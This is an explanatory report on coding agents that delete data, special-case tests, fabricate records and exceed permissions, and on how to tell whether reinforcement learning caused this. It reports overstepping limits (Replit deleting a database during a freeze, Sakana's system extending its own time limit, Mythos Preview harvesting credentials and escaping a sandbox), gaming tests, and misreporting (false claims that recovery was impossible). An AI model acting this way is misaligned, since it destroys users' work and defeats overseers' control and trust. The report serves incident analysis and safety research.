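# Destructive and overreaching actions by coding agents, and the evidence that reinforcement learning taught them

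## How coding agents are trained, and what it takes to trace an action to training

A coding agent is a language model that works on software over many steps, using tools to run commands and edit files. A user describes a task in ordinary words, and the agent reads the code, changes it, runs the project's tests and reports back. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code are two examples. Between 2024 and 2026, users, companies and the developers of these products recorded agents rigging tests, deleting data, overwriting other people's work and using access that nobody had given them.

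One suspected cause of destructive actions by coding agents is reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and a program scores the attempts. The suspicion is reasonable but hard to check, because a bad action can also come from a vague prompt, loose permissions or a plain error, and the damage on the user's disk looks the same in each case.

### The training loop

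A developer first trains a model to predict a very large body of text. This stage is called pretraining, and it produces the base model. All later training is post-training, which usually includes practice on written example answers and then reinforcement learning. For use, the developer wraps the finished model in a scaffold, which includes the system prompt with its standing instructions, the tools, the permission settings, the automatic checks and often a sandbox, a closed-off environment that limits what a command can reach. Developers can work on either the model or the scaffold. *Agent-RLVR* (2025) describes early software agents whose developers improved the scaffold around a fixed model, and later ones whose developers kept the scaffold constant and trained the model.

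Reinforcement learning for a coding agent starts from a task, typically a code repository with a known bug and a set of tests that should pass once the bug is fixed. The repository sits in a container, a disposable environment that behaves like a separate computer. Each complete attempt the model makes at the task is called a rollout. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that a rollout usually takes 15 to 50 actions and that each task gets 8 to 16 rollouts. A grader, either a program or another model, gives each rollout a numerical reward. In the simplest design, the grader runs the tests and returns 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. According to the survey *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), the open-source agent DeepSWE was trained with verified task completion as its only reward, and the developers of Qwen3-Coder ran 20,000 environments in parallel.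 OpenAI has published less about its own training, but its *Addendum to o3 and o4-mini system card* (2025) describes reinforcement learning on real coding tasks that taught Codex, among other things, to run tests repeatedly until they pass.

The update comes last. Yang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *InT*, set out the standard rule, called the policy gradient. With the average reward subtracted, as is usual, it reads:

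θ ← θ + α · E[ A(x, y) · ∇θ log πθ(y | x) ]

In this formula, x is the task and y is the rollout, meaning everything the model wrote, including commands. θ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and πθ(y | x) is the probability that a model with those parameters produces y given x. The term ∇θ log πθ(y | x) is the direction to move the parameters to make that rollout more likely. The advantage, A(x, y), is the rollout's reward minus the mean reward of all rollouts on the same task. The learning rate α sets the size of the step, and E is the average over the sampled tasks and rollouts. The update makes rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

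The log-probability of a rollout is the sum of the log-probabilities of its steps, so the same number A multiplies each one. Yang and colleagues point out that this can reinforce steps that play no role in reaching the solution. Their experiments concern mathematical reasoning, but the pseudo-code in *One Tool Is Enough* (2025), for an agent that searches code repositories, has the same structure. It samples a group of rollouts, scores them, subtracts the mean from each score, and assigns the result to every action in that rollout.

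*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes uniform credit as the default in most training of language models, but the survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) counts 56 core methods for dividing credit more finely. One method, in *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026), returns to a chosen step, takes a different action, continues to the end in the real environment, and credits the original action with the difference in final reward. OpenAI's addendum does not name the algorithm used to train Codex, so readers cannot tell from it how finely that algorithm assigns credit.

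### An invented example

Suppose a model makes ten rollouts on one task, and the grader checks only whether the visible tests pass. Two rollouts solve the task. Three special-case the tests, which means their code recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers, but fails on anything else. In the other five, the model stops and reports a problem. The numbers are made up for illustration. The table also gives the result for a stricter grader, which runs extra tests that the model cannot read.

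| What the rollout does | Rollouts | Advantage, visible tests only (mean reward 0.5) | Advantage, with hidden tests (mean reward 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solves the task | 2 | +0.5 | +0.8 |
| Special-cases the tests | 3 | +0.5 | −0.2 |
| Stops and reports a problem | 5 | −0.5 | −0.2 |

With visible tests only, training reinforces each special-casing rollout exactly as much as each honest solution. Because there are more special-casing rollouts, that strategy gets more reinforcement in total (three times 0.5, against two times 0.5). Training also makes stopping less likely. Adding hidden tests makes training discourage special-casing, but it doesn't help the agent that stops and tells the truth, because a correct report still earns 0.

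Impossible tasks make this worse. If a task has no legitimate solution, and nine of ten rollouts stop while the other special-cases the tests, the mean reward is 0.1 and the cheating rollout gets an advantage of +0.9. GRPO, a widely used version of the rule, also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which is 0.3 here, so the advantage becomes +3. In the original example, the same division gives only +1 and −1. A rare success on a hard task therefore gets a large advantage, whether or not it was legitimate. If all ten rollouts stop, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

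If the agent in one of the two honest solutions carelessly deletes a folder of notes before running the tests, the reward is still 1 because the tests do not use the notes. The deletion then receives +0.5, like every other step in that solution.

A single lucky rollout is not enough to make deletion a habit, though, because the pushes cancel over many groups if deletions are equally common in passing and failing rollouts. If deletions appear in three of the five passing rollouts and one of the five failing ones, the pushes add up to 3 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.5 = +1.0, and deletion becomes more common. This can happen because deleting helps, for instance by clearing out old files that break the tests. It can also happen because, when the agent acts more boldly, it both deletes more and finishes the task more often. Step-by-step replay would remove the second effect, since the tests pass with or without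 the deletion, but not the first.

### Four kinds of behaviour

Special-casing tests harms users by leading them to believe falsely that the code works, though it destroys nothing. It is also the behaviour with the most direct link to reward, since the grader rewards passing the tests.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) lists four short commands that can destroy data, and notes that carrying out simple requests such as "clean the folder" or "reset the branch" can involve them. `rm -rf` deletes a folder and everything in it without asking for confirmation. The other three belong to Git, the program that most software teams use to store a project's history. `git clean -xfd` deletes every file that Git is not tracking, which often includes local settings and unsaved experiments. `git reset --hard` returns the tracked files to a saved version and discards later changes that nobody has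 saved to the history. `git push --force` replaces the shared copy of a branch (a parallel line of work) with the agent's own copy.

That last command, a force-push, often causes a third kind of harm, overwriting other people's work. If a colleague has added changes to the shared branch in the meantime, the force-push removes them. An agent can do the same on one machine by reverting edits that its user made while it was working. OpenAI observed that its Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they encountered such edits. The distinction between overwriting someone else's work and ordinary deletion matters for training because a typical training container has no second person in it.

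The fourth kind is exceeding permissions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples from the company's internal incident log. One agent hit a login error and began searching configuration files for other access tokens. Another retried a software release with a flag that skips the safety check after the check failed. Such actions don't necessarily destroy anything, and they may help finish the task.

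The expected link to reward differs a good deal among the four kinds of behavior. A test-based grader rewards special-casing directly, but it rewards the other three only when they remove an obstacle or happen to accompany success. Evidence about one kind should therefore not automatically count as evidence about the others.

### Rival explanations

Suppose an agent has deleted a folder that its user needed. Seven explanations deserve consideration, and several can hold at once.

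Three of the possible explanations concern reinforcement learning. Training may have reinforced the specific strategy, because deleting an awkward folder often came before a passing test. It may instead have reinforced something broader, such as persistence, which leads to deletion on this particular machine. Or it may never have taught caution, because wiping a disposable container harms no one and so doesn't lower a rollout's reward. The model would then be as careless after training as before. A reinforced strategy calls for a better grader, excessive persistence calls for tasks that reward stopping, and missing caution calls for tasks that penalize carelessness.

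The model may also have learned the behaviour before reinforcement learning began. Public code contains plenty of forced deletions and hard-coded answers, and a base model can reproduce both. Reinforcement learning may still play a role, but it can only strengthen what a model already produces at least occasionally. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) wanted to teach a small model a behaviour through rewards, but first had to introduce it with 200 steps of ordinary training on ten written examples.

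Alternatively, the prompt may have invited the action. A user at Anthropic asked an agent to "clean up old branches", and the agent listed the branches on the shared server and issued a command to delete some of them. The user may have meant only the copies on the local machine.

The scaffold explanation is that loose permissions allowed the model's attempt to succeed, but this does not explain why the model made the attempt. By default, Codex confines file edits to the current project and blocks network access, and OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 system card* (2025) explains that users can loosen both limits. Anthropic found that users accept 93% of the permission requests that Claude Code shows them, which makes manual approval a weak barrier. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announces that the default has changed from manual approval to an automated check that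 blocks risky actions.

Finally, the model may have made a mistake. Willison (2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI on a handful of cases in which GPT-5.6 unexpectedly deleted files. Most commonly, the model tried to point the variable that holds the location of the user's home folder at a temporary folder, and then deleted the real home folder. Sottiaux called this an honest mistake and added that it mostly happened with full access on and the sandbox off, so two of the seven explanations apply here.

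Anthropic separates honest mistakes from "overeager" behaviour, in which the agent pursues the user's goal but goes beyond what the user would approve. Its other two categories are instructions that an attacker has planted in a file or web page, and a model with a goal of its own. Separating mistakes from overeager behaviour is useful, but the label "overeager" doesn't identify the cause, and any of the three training explanations would fit. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sorts causes into system factors (training, system prompt and scaffold), context (the task, the tools and the available information) and errors in the agent's handling of a situation. It treats an incident as the end of a chain that can include all three, which seems closer to how these cases work than looking for a single cause.

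### Four tests of a training cause

An action alone is weak evidence of what caused it. *Model Incrimination* makes this point about misalignment, since a confused model can do the same thing as a malicious one, and the point applies equally to whether training taught the action. Four other kinds of evidence can narrow down the possible causes.

One test is whether the grader rewarded the act during training. This requires the rollouts and their scores. Scores for rollouts containing the act must be compared with the group average, because a deletion in a successful rollout means little if deletions were just as common in failed ones. A clear positive result shows that training encouraged the act, but not how much it changed the model's behaviour or whether a later incident had the same origin. A negative result is evidence against the model having learned that specific strategy in training,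 but a general disposition learned there could still lead to acts that never occurred in training.

Researchers have tried to trace behaviours back to the exact rollouts that taught them. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) calls the reinforcement-learning phase a critical gap for such methods. Nautiyal tested several of them on a model that had learned to answer the nonsense word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT", a behaviour with a known cause. The methods compare the parameter change that a rollout produces with the change that would produce the behaviour. They scored four to five times chance, but a control that ranked training steps only by the size of the parameter change scored 4.2 to 4.5 times chance, and matched or beat the best method in two of three runs. The methods were mostly finding the steps at which the model learned anything at all. For now, claims to have located the responsible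 rollouts this way deserve suspicion.

A second test is whether the act became more frequent as training went on. The developer runs saved versions of the model on the same tasks, with the same prompt and tools. Pretraining, the prompt and the scaffold are the same for every version, so a rise is evidence that they are not the full explanation. It does not show whether training reinforced a strategy or a disposition. A rise may also come from growing ability, since a model that works longer and finds more files has more chances to delete one. Results can also vary widely between runs with identical settings. In three such runs by Nautiyal, the planted behaviour ended up in 100%, 40% and 70% of test prompts.

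The strongest evidence comes from changing the reward and training again. Nautiyal did a version of this in an earlier, closely matched set of runs. Removing the rollouts that had earned a bonus for the planted behaviour lowered its frequency by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points, while removing the same number of random rollouts changed nothing, as one would expect if the effect were causal. In one run the behaviour still appeared in about 65% of test prompts afterwards, because the seeding had already taught much of it. The study has a single author and used a nonsense word in a model with 1.5 billion parameters, so it demonstrates the method but provides little evidence about why coding agents delete databases.

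If removing a reward from training eliminates an act, the reward was probably a cause. But if the act declines after a developer adds a new penalty, that shows only that training can suppress the act, not where it came from.

The remaining test keeps the model fixed and varies everything else. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) automates this test with software that edits a prompt, samples 30 responses, and checks whether the behaviour has changed. According to Anthropic's account of the work, each behaviour gets 5 to 15 such experiments. If an action persists across many different prompts and tools, it probably has a source in the model. The test cannot identify that source, because habits from pretraining, habits from reinforcement learning, and systematic errors can all persist when the prompt changes.

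If an act disappears when the prompt changes, that is also limited evidence about its cause. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* recounts an investigation by Rajamanoharan and Nanda of models that disabled a shutdown mechanism, against instructions, while solving maths problems. The models stopped doing this once the prompt made clear that the shutdown instruction took priority, which suggests that conflicting instructions had confused them. But training could have taught them to favour finishing the task when instructions conflict, and a clearer prompt would hide that habit without removing it. In the comments on *why did my model do that*, a post about diagnosing suspicious acts, a co-author conceded that confusion over the user's intent fitted all the evidence about OpenAI's model o3 but was "far from conclusive".

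Outsiders can vary the prompt for any model they can run, and they can also retrain openly available models. For commercial agents, the developer holds the training rollouts, the saved versions of the model and the reward. According to Ezell and colleagues, even determining whether the prompt, the scaffold or an error caused an action requires the full activity log, documentation of the system and its recent changes, and details of the tools. Public incident databases, which draw on news coverage and voluntary submissions, generally contain none of these.

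## Reports from users and companies, 2024 to 2026

Most public reports of destructive coding agents begin with a post by the person who lost the data. News outlets repeat the post, and sometimes the company behind the agent confirms part of it. The reports therefore vary in detail. Some users explain exactly what they asked for and what the agent could access, while others post little more than a screenshot.

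### Two cases from 2024

Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, had written a small agent that let Anthropic's Claude run commands and read their output. In autumn 2024 he asked it to find his desktop computer on the local network and log in over SSH, the standard way of running commands on another machine, and left it to work unwatched. After logging in, the agent went on to upgrade the desktop's software, including the core of the operating system, and edited the settings that control how the machine starts. The computer then failed to start. Ezell and colleagues cite the case to show how much an agent's tools matter, since SSH access allowed the agent's stray decision to break the computer. Shlegeris is the only source for the story, though a well-informed one, since he wrote the agent.

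In August 2024, the Tokyo company Sakana AI reported that its AI Scientist had overreached. The system used language models to propose machine-learning experiments, write and run the code, and draft a paper. When experiments exceeded the time limit Sakana had set, the system sometimes edited the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiment faster. In another run, it wrote code that kept starting new copies of itself until someone intervened. Sakana reported no lasting damage and recommended running the system in a sandbox.

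Extending the time limit looks like reward hacking, because it removes a constraint without doing the work to meet it. Sakana's own rewards cannot have taught this behavior, because Sakana built a scaffold around general-purpose models from several developers and did not train a model for this job. The developers' earlier training may have taught it, or the models may have treated the timeout as another error to fix in a file they could edit.

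### Replit's agent and the SaaStr database

Replit sells a service in which users describe an application in ordinary language and an agent writes, tests and publishes it. Jason Lemkin, who founded SaaStr, a community for people who build software businesses, tried the service in July 2025 and posted about it as he went. According to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025), he was enthusiastic until 18 July, when he complained that the agent was covering up bugs with fake data and reports, and misreporting a unit test (an automatic check on one small piece of code).

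The agent deleted Lemkin's live database even though he had declared a "code and action freeze", under which it was to change nothing without his permission. Beatrice Nolan reported in Fortune in July 2025 that the lost data covered more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The freeze was only an instruction. Lemkin found no way to make the service enforce it, and the agent could write to the live database while doing development work. On 20 July he asked for another freeze, and by his account the agent broke it within seconds.

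The agent also told Lemkin that he could not recover the database because it had destroyed every version. He tried a rollback anyway, and it worked.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable. He announced three changes, all to the scaffold: automatic separation of development and production databases, better rollbacks, and a mode in which the agent can only plan.

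Lemkin also complained that the agent fabricated data, which is a different kind of behaviour from the deletion and isn't covered by Masad's statement as Fortune quotes it. In a video, Lemkin described a database of 4,000 fictional people and said he had told the agent eleven times, in capital letters, not to do this. The Register places that remark directly after the fictional records, so it probably refers to the fabrication, although it is easy to read it as being about the deletion. The fabrication is closer to special-casing tests than the deletion is, because invented records make an application look as if it works, and a grader that checked only the appearance would reward them. Neither outlet names the model behind Replit's agent, so a reader can't look into how its developer trained it.

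### Deletion in the course of ordinary work

Some reports concern routine edits. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, OpenAI's review of user complaints about Codex, says that when the model failed to apply a patch (a set of line-by-line changes to a file), it sometimes deleted the file and rewrote it from scratch. OpenAI called this "correct in the limit", since the file ends up as intended if both steps succeed. But the file is lost if the user interrupts the agent after the deletion or if the rewrite fails. OpenAI planned to restrict such sequences of edits in the short run and to improve later models.

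This modest complaint is more plausibly linked to reward than most of the dramatic ones. In a training container, the file normally comes back and the tests pass. A rollout that used the workaround would therefore get the same reward as one that repaired the patch, and more than one that gave up. This is an inference from how test-based graders work, because OpenAI did not report in its review of the complaints how often the workaround appeared in training or how much reward it received.

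By contrast, a case from February 2026 looks like a simple mistake. A user had asked for a script to delete Python's cache folders, which hold compiled copies of code and are safe to remove. Gizmochina's *Single character in AI generated script wipes developers hard drive* (2026), citing the user's post, reports that the script was written in PowerShell, one of Windows' two command languages, but passed the deletion to the other, which treats quotation marks differently. As a result, a backslash meant to escape a quotation mark was read as the whole path. On Windows, a lone backslash means the top of the current drive, and the deletion command was set to run silently and include all subfolders. The user lost the contents of the F: drive, including project files.

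A user replying in *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, reported a similar incident with an earlier model, which the user called "GPT Codex 5.4". The user asked the agent to delete unnecessary files in the project folder, but it began deleting files across the whole C: drive. The user estimated the loss at 700 GB. OpenAI has not confirmed this report, and the user doesn't give the command the agent ran, so it is unclear whether another mangled path was the cause.

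### The GPT-5.6 Sol deletions of July 2026

*OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* (Ticong, 2026) describes complaints that three developers made within days of one another about GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's newest flagship model.

Joey Kudish said that the model finished his task correctly and then began a clean-up he had not asked for. It started a subagent, a second agent that handles part of the work, and gave it a wrong or incomplete path. The subagent then began deleting files from his home directory. Kudish had backups and recovered.

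Bruno Lemos lost data in a live database. In his screenshot, the model writes that it had "mistakenly ran destructive integration tests", which cleared the tables. Integration tests check that the parts of a program work together, and many of them empty the database first so that every run starts from the same state. This is harmless on a test database. The tests were presumably connected to the live one, but the screenshot doesn't show how that happened.

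Matt Shumer, a technology investor and the founder of an AI company, lost what he called "almost ALL" of the files on his Mac. His screenshot shows an `rm -rf` command. Shumer acknowledged using full-access mode and later said that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had contacted him to offer help. Ticong reports a recovery only in Kudish's case.

Codex users could then choose among several levels of permission. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a default mode that often asks the user for approval, a full-access mode that gives up oversight for convenience, and a newer mode, Auto-review, in which a separate agent approves or rejects any action that crosses the sandbox boundary. OpenAI had released Auto-review in April, about three months before the deletions.

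Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team, responded that the model had usually confused a temporary folder with the real home folder while changing the HOME variable. In the statement Willison quotes, he said that the sandbox and Auto-review were typically off in these cases. Slashdot's *OpenAI Acknowledges GPT-5.6 May Accidentally Delete Files, Calls It 'Honest Mistake'* quotes him adding that OpenAI doesn't want the model to behave this way even when users have turned every safeguard off, and that it happens "extremely rarely".

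Sottiaux's account fits Shumer's loss well. Techzine's *OpenAI explains why GPT-5.6 Sol deletes files* connects the two, although Sottiaux's statement names no user. The account doesn't fit the loss reported by Lemos, whose data disappeared from a database. It could fit Kudish's case if the wrong path that reached his subagent came from HOME, but that is unclear.

### How clearing a temporary folder can delete the real home directory

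HOME is an environment variable, a named value that the shell (the program that runs typed commands) passes to every program it starts. It holds the location of the user's personal folder. For a Mac user named Ana, this would be `/Users/ana`, which contains her documents, photos, settings and usually her code.

An agent can have a good reason to change HOME. Many programs read their settings from the home directory and write files there, so a test can pick up the user's own settings or leave files behind. To avoid both, the agent creates an empty folder, sets HOME to that folder for the test, and deletes the folder afterwards. Sottiaux did not give the exact commands, but the sequence in this table would produce the result he described.

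| Command | Purpose | Value of HOME when the shell reads the command |
|---|---|---|
| `mkdir /tmp/trial` | Create an empty temporary folder | `/Users/ana` |
| `HOME=/tmp/trial ./run_tests` | Run the tests with the temporary folder as HOME | `/Users/ana` (the tests themselves receive `/tmp/trial`) |
| `rm -rf "$HOME"` | Delete the temporary folder | `/Users/ana` |

Writing `HOME=/tmp/trial` in front of a command changes HOME only for that command. By the third line, HOME has its usual value again, so the shell replaces `"$HOME"` with `/Users/ana`, and `rm -rf` deletes Ana's folder without moving anything to the Trash.

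An agent can also delete the user's home folder in other ways. The command `export HOME=/tmp/trial` changes HOME for the rest of a shell session, but many agents start a new shell for each command. HOME has its old value in the new shell, so a clean-up command that deletes the folder named by HOME deletes the user's home folder. An agent may also write a line that changes HOME only if it first creates the temporary folder. If that step fails, HOME keeps its old value and the clean-up deletes the user's home folder.

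The deletion command has the same text whether it is harmless or disastrous, so a safety check has to work out what HOME contains at that moment. If the agent had stored the path in a new variable such as `TRIAL_DIR` and the value had gone missing, `rm -rf "$TRIAL_DIR"` would have had an empty path and deleted nothing. When HOME loses its temporary value, it reverts to the user's real home directory, so the same mistake deletes the user's own files.

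News reports got some of these details wrong. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* calls HOME a temporary directory variable, and Techzine's summary says the model cleared the variable, which would not delete any files by itself.

OpenAI first responded in July by updating the developer message (its standing instructions to the model), steering users towards safer permission modes and adding safeguards to the scaffold. Sottiaux also promised a full post-mortem. Accounts of the August fix are second-hand but are consistent with the mechanism. Daily News' *OpenAI Mitigates Codex File Deletion Issue Caused by GPT-5.6 Models* lists an instruction not to reuse system variables such as HOME, stronger automatic checks on risky deletions, and more safety training by reinforcement learning. According to Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without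 Consent* (2026), Codex now checks the target of any deletion command before running it.

According to Sottiaux, the model itself decided to redirect HOME and wrote the deletion command, which makes its training a possible cause. Renascence instead describes the fault as a bug in which Codex triggered a clean-up routine on the wrong folder, which sounds like a defect in ordinary product code.

### Similar losses with Claude

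The developer Sebastien Guillemot lost his home directory in much the same way in August 2026, while using a different company's models. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* reports that he had asked Anthropic's Claude Fable for a script that would give each of his agents its own temporary folder and delete the folder afterwards. Fable proposed extra logic to protect folders still in use, and Guillemot told it the code was too complicated. Fable then started reviewing its own work. Anthropic's software flagged the script as risky and switched the session to other models, ending with the less capable Opus 4.8.

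Opus 4.8 tested whether the script would recognise the home directory as dangerous to delete. The script did, but the test's clean-up step used the same variable name as the test and deleted the home directory. Guillemot lost 700 GB, including a week's work, and recovered most of it from Git, session logs and other records. Tom's Hardware suspects that the switch to a weaker model contributed, but nobody seems to have run the same session with Fable to check.

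TechRadar's *'I broke something'* recounts a Reddit post from September in which another developer described losing live files to Claude Code. He had told the agent to copy the files it needed, repair and test the copies, and leave the originals alone. One of the copied test environments contained 614 junctions, which look like folders on Windows but point to another location, in this case to the live files. When the agent cleaned up, it followed the junctions and removed about 55,550 files in under two minutes, 48,218 of them live. It also destroyed the Git history needed to restore them. The post has since disappeared from Reddit, so outsiders cannot examine it further.

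### What these reports leave out

Nobody outside the companies knows how many sessions lie behind these losses, so ten deletions could mean one in a thousand sessions or one in a million. Sottiaux gave no number for "extremely rarely." Lemos wrote that no other model had ever done this to him, according to the Ukrainian news report *Нова флагманська модель OpenAI самостійно видаляє файли* (Сизов, 2026), but one developer's history is a very small sample. Сизов also cautions that a few such claims are not statistical evidence against the model, since many other things could have gone wrong.

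A cluster of reports in July 2026 also does not show that the problem began then, because a new flagship model attracts heavy use and close attention. The forum user's report about the earlier Codex model suggests that it began before that. Complaints continued after the August fix. On Codex's public issue tracker, the user lasertiger blamed a newer model, gpt-6-sol, for more than $10,000 in costs (*Told to reboot a server, it destroyed systemd, destroyed containers*). OpenAI has not confirmed that complaint either, and it concerns a server, so it is weak evidence of whether the HOME fix worked.

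Full-access mode also skews which mistakes get reported. A model might confuse HOME just as often inside a sandbox, but there the deletion would fail and the user might never notice. Reports therefore show where mistakes do harm, which can be quite different from where models make them. Ezell and colleagues contrast this with aviation, where formal reporting systems collect near misses as well as accidents. For coding agents, the equivalent of a near miss is a blocked command, which may be recorded only in the developer's logs.

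An erased hard drive also makes a better headline than special-cased tests, which a user may take months to discover. Public cases therefore include many deletions and few special-cased tests, even though special-cased tests have the most direct link to reward.

### An agent's explanation of itself

When Lemkin questioned Replit's agent, it wrote that it had panicked when database queries returned nothing, run commands without authorization and violated his instructions. It called the episode a "catastrophic failure on my part". News reports covered these statements at length, but they may not reveal the agent's actual motive.

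But the agent produced the confession in the same way as any other reply, by generating text that would plausibly follow the conversation so far, including Lemkin's angry question. The conversation can contain the commands and their output, which helps a model describe what it did, but it doesn't contain the calculations inside the model that made the deletion command likely. People who explain their own accidents often say they panicked, and pretraining text includes many such explanations, so the word "panicked" could appear in the reply whatever the actual cause.

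Lemkin could test the agent's claim that recovery was impossible, and it was false. The agent's account of its own reasons is harder to test and deserves less trust. Lemkin told Fortune that with more experience he would have challenged what the agent told him about the database.

Agents' statements about their actions are more useful. In the junction case, the agent told its user "I broke something", and the missing files confirmed this. Lemos's agent cited destructive integration tests, and Lemos could see that the tables were empty. Even the remark about empty queries is somewhat useful as a lead. An investigator with the log could check whether the queries had returned nothing just before the deletion, then rerun the session with normal results to see whether the model still deleted the data.

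Sottiaux's phrase "honest mistake" is better evidence than an agent's confession because OpenAI had investigated the reports. It is still an interpretation, though, and OpenAI has an interest in giving the mildest interpretation.

### Error, disregard and training

The cases vary in how much they look like mistakes and how much like overreach, and several look like both.

| Case | Signs of a mistake | Signs of overreach or disregard |
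|---|---|---|
| Shlegeris's desktop | The upgrade left the machine unable to start | The agent carried on after the login he had requested |
| Sakana's time limit | None; the edit did what it was meant to do | The system changed a limit that Sakana had set |
| Replit's deletion | A false belief about recovery, after the event | The agent acted during a declared freeze |
| Shumer's Mac | The HOME confusion, if Sottiaux's account applies | None reported |
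| Kudish's files | A wrong path reached the subagent | The agent began a clean-up he had not requested |
| Lemos's database | The agent ran destructive tests on live data | None reported |
| Guillemot's home directory | One variable name served two purposes | The review was the model's own idea |
| The Windows junctions | The agent took pointers for real folders | The result broke an instruction to leave originals alone |

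Sakana's system is the clearest case of overreach, since it edited its own time limit. Replit's deletion looks most like an agent ignoring an explicit instruction. The script that erased the F: drive is probably the clearest case of simple error. In the junction case, the agent did exactly what its user had forbidden, but it seems to have believed it was deleting copies, so the outcome alone can mislead. Kudish's case involved both overreach and error, because the agent's overreach led to the situation in which a wrong path caused the damage.

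An error can still have a cause in training. Redirecting HOME is a handy way around permission problems and unwanted settings, and training may have reinforced it because it helped tests pass. The model would then have learned the habit that made the accidental slip in the clean-up possible. Or training may never have taught caution about home directories, because the ones in disposable training containers hold nothing that anyone needs. The public reports contain no direct evidence for either possibility. A model could also have picked up the pattern from code written by humans, who confuse variables in shell scripts too.

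OpenAI's and Anthropic's models made similar mistakes, which makes it less likely that a quirk of one company's reward fully explains them. But the similarity doesn't show which of these explanations is right. Both companies pretrain on large amounts of public code and then use reinforcement learning, and a shell script that reuses a variable can mislead either company's model.

An agent's disregard of an instruction does not prove that reinforcement learning taught it to overreach, either. A base model does not reliably obey instructions, and developers instil most of that habit in post-training. When an agent ignores a freeze, its training may have rewarded finishing the task too strongly or taught obedience too weakly. The freeze may also have been far back in a long conversation, or the scaffold may have included a competing instruction to keep going. According to The Decoder, OpenAI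 had found that system prompts urging persistence made GPT-5.6's destructive behaviour worse, and had documented such behaviour before the model's release.

Even a developer with full access to a model's training can struggle to find the cause of its behavior. Ezell and colleagues describe an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that made the chatbot excessively flattering. OpenAI had the model, the data and the list of changes, but concluded only that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, "may have played a part" in combination. Lemkin, Shumer and Guillemot had far less information than OpenAI did.

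## What developers found when they monitored and tested their own models

The company that runs a coding agent can count how many sessions went well, which a user who loses data cannot do. Anthropic and OpenAI give their own staff early versions of new models, and use other models to read the session records and flag bad behaviour. They also write tests designed to elicit overreach. Both companies publish some of the results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models.

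### From special-cased tests to invented emails

In its February 2025 system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic reported that the model sometimes special-cased tests. By the time Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, it was also testing for "overly agentic" behaviour, in which a model does more than the user asked.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, describes an updated version of this test. The model operates a computer through its graphical interface, and the testers have removed something the task requires. For example, the user might ask the model to forward an email that does not exist. The model should report the problem and ask what to do, but an overreaching model writes an email itself and forwards that. In another case, the user asked the model to tag a nonexistent issue (an entry in a project's list of bugs and tasks), and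 Mythos Preview sometimes created the issue and then tagged it.

Like the fictional records in Lemkin's database, these inventions could pass a grader that checked only whether the output looked right. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview invented things like this much less often than Opus 4.6, and that it cheated on impossible coding tasks slightly less often than earlier Claude models.

### Reckless actions by Claude Mythos Preview

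Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, and in April the company offered the model to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity work. By then, Anthropic had recorded a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with earlier versions of the model. Anthropic calls many of these actions "reckless", meaning that the model appeared to ignore common-sense or explicit safety limits, whether or not it had weighed the risks.

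One researcher asked the model to stop one evaluation that was no longer producing useful results. The model stopped every similar evaluation on the server, including other users', despite specific warnings to be careful. Another employee asked for help with some code-related material, and the model posted it on a public GitHub page. In several cases, the model inspected the memory of running programs and obtained credentials that Anthropic had chosen not to give it. In another case, it found a way to edit files that it had no permission to edit, and it kept the changes out of the Git history.

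In one test, a simulated user told the model to break out of its sandbox and send a message to the researcher in charge. The model did both, then overreached by publishing details of its method on several obscure but public websites, which nobody had asked it to do.

Anthropic's automated monitoring of internal sessions gave upper limits for several kinds of behaviour. A completion is presumably a single response by the model, so a long session contains many.

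| Behaviour | Example | Share of completions |
|---|---|---|
| Getting around a restriction | Searching for Slack or GitHub credentials when it had none | Under 0.01% |
| Starting a subagent with looser permissions than the user probably intended | Writing a script that simulated a keypress to approve the subagent's command | Under 0.01% |
| Clear dishonesty | Planting security flaws in sandboxed software and presenting them as discoveries | Under 0.0002% |
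| Sending data out without authorization | Putting confidential information on a web page that outsiders could open | Under 0.0002% |

The figures look reassuring partly because they are measured per completion, not per session. If each session had 200 completions, each with an independent 0.01% chance of containing a bypass, about 2% of sessions would contain one. The real share is probably lower, because bypasses are likely to cluster in the same sessions. Anthropic saw them most often when the model lacked access that its task required, or when an outage or bug blocked its progress. Trained persistence could explain this pattern, but so could the model mistaking a deliberate restriction for a technical fault.

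### Two tests of destructiveness

The incidents led Anthropic to build two new tests. In one, the model takes over a half-finished task that is hard to complete without side effects, under time pressure and with no human to consult. Another model simulates the output of the first model's commands, so no real system can be damaged. Anthropic counts destructive actions and also runs in which the model gives up without looking properly for a safe solution, because otherwise a model that refused every task would get a perfect score. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview took destructive actions 0.3% of the time and was ineffective another 0.5% of the time. These were the lowest rates among the models it compared, which included Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and an early version of Mythos Preview.

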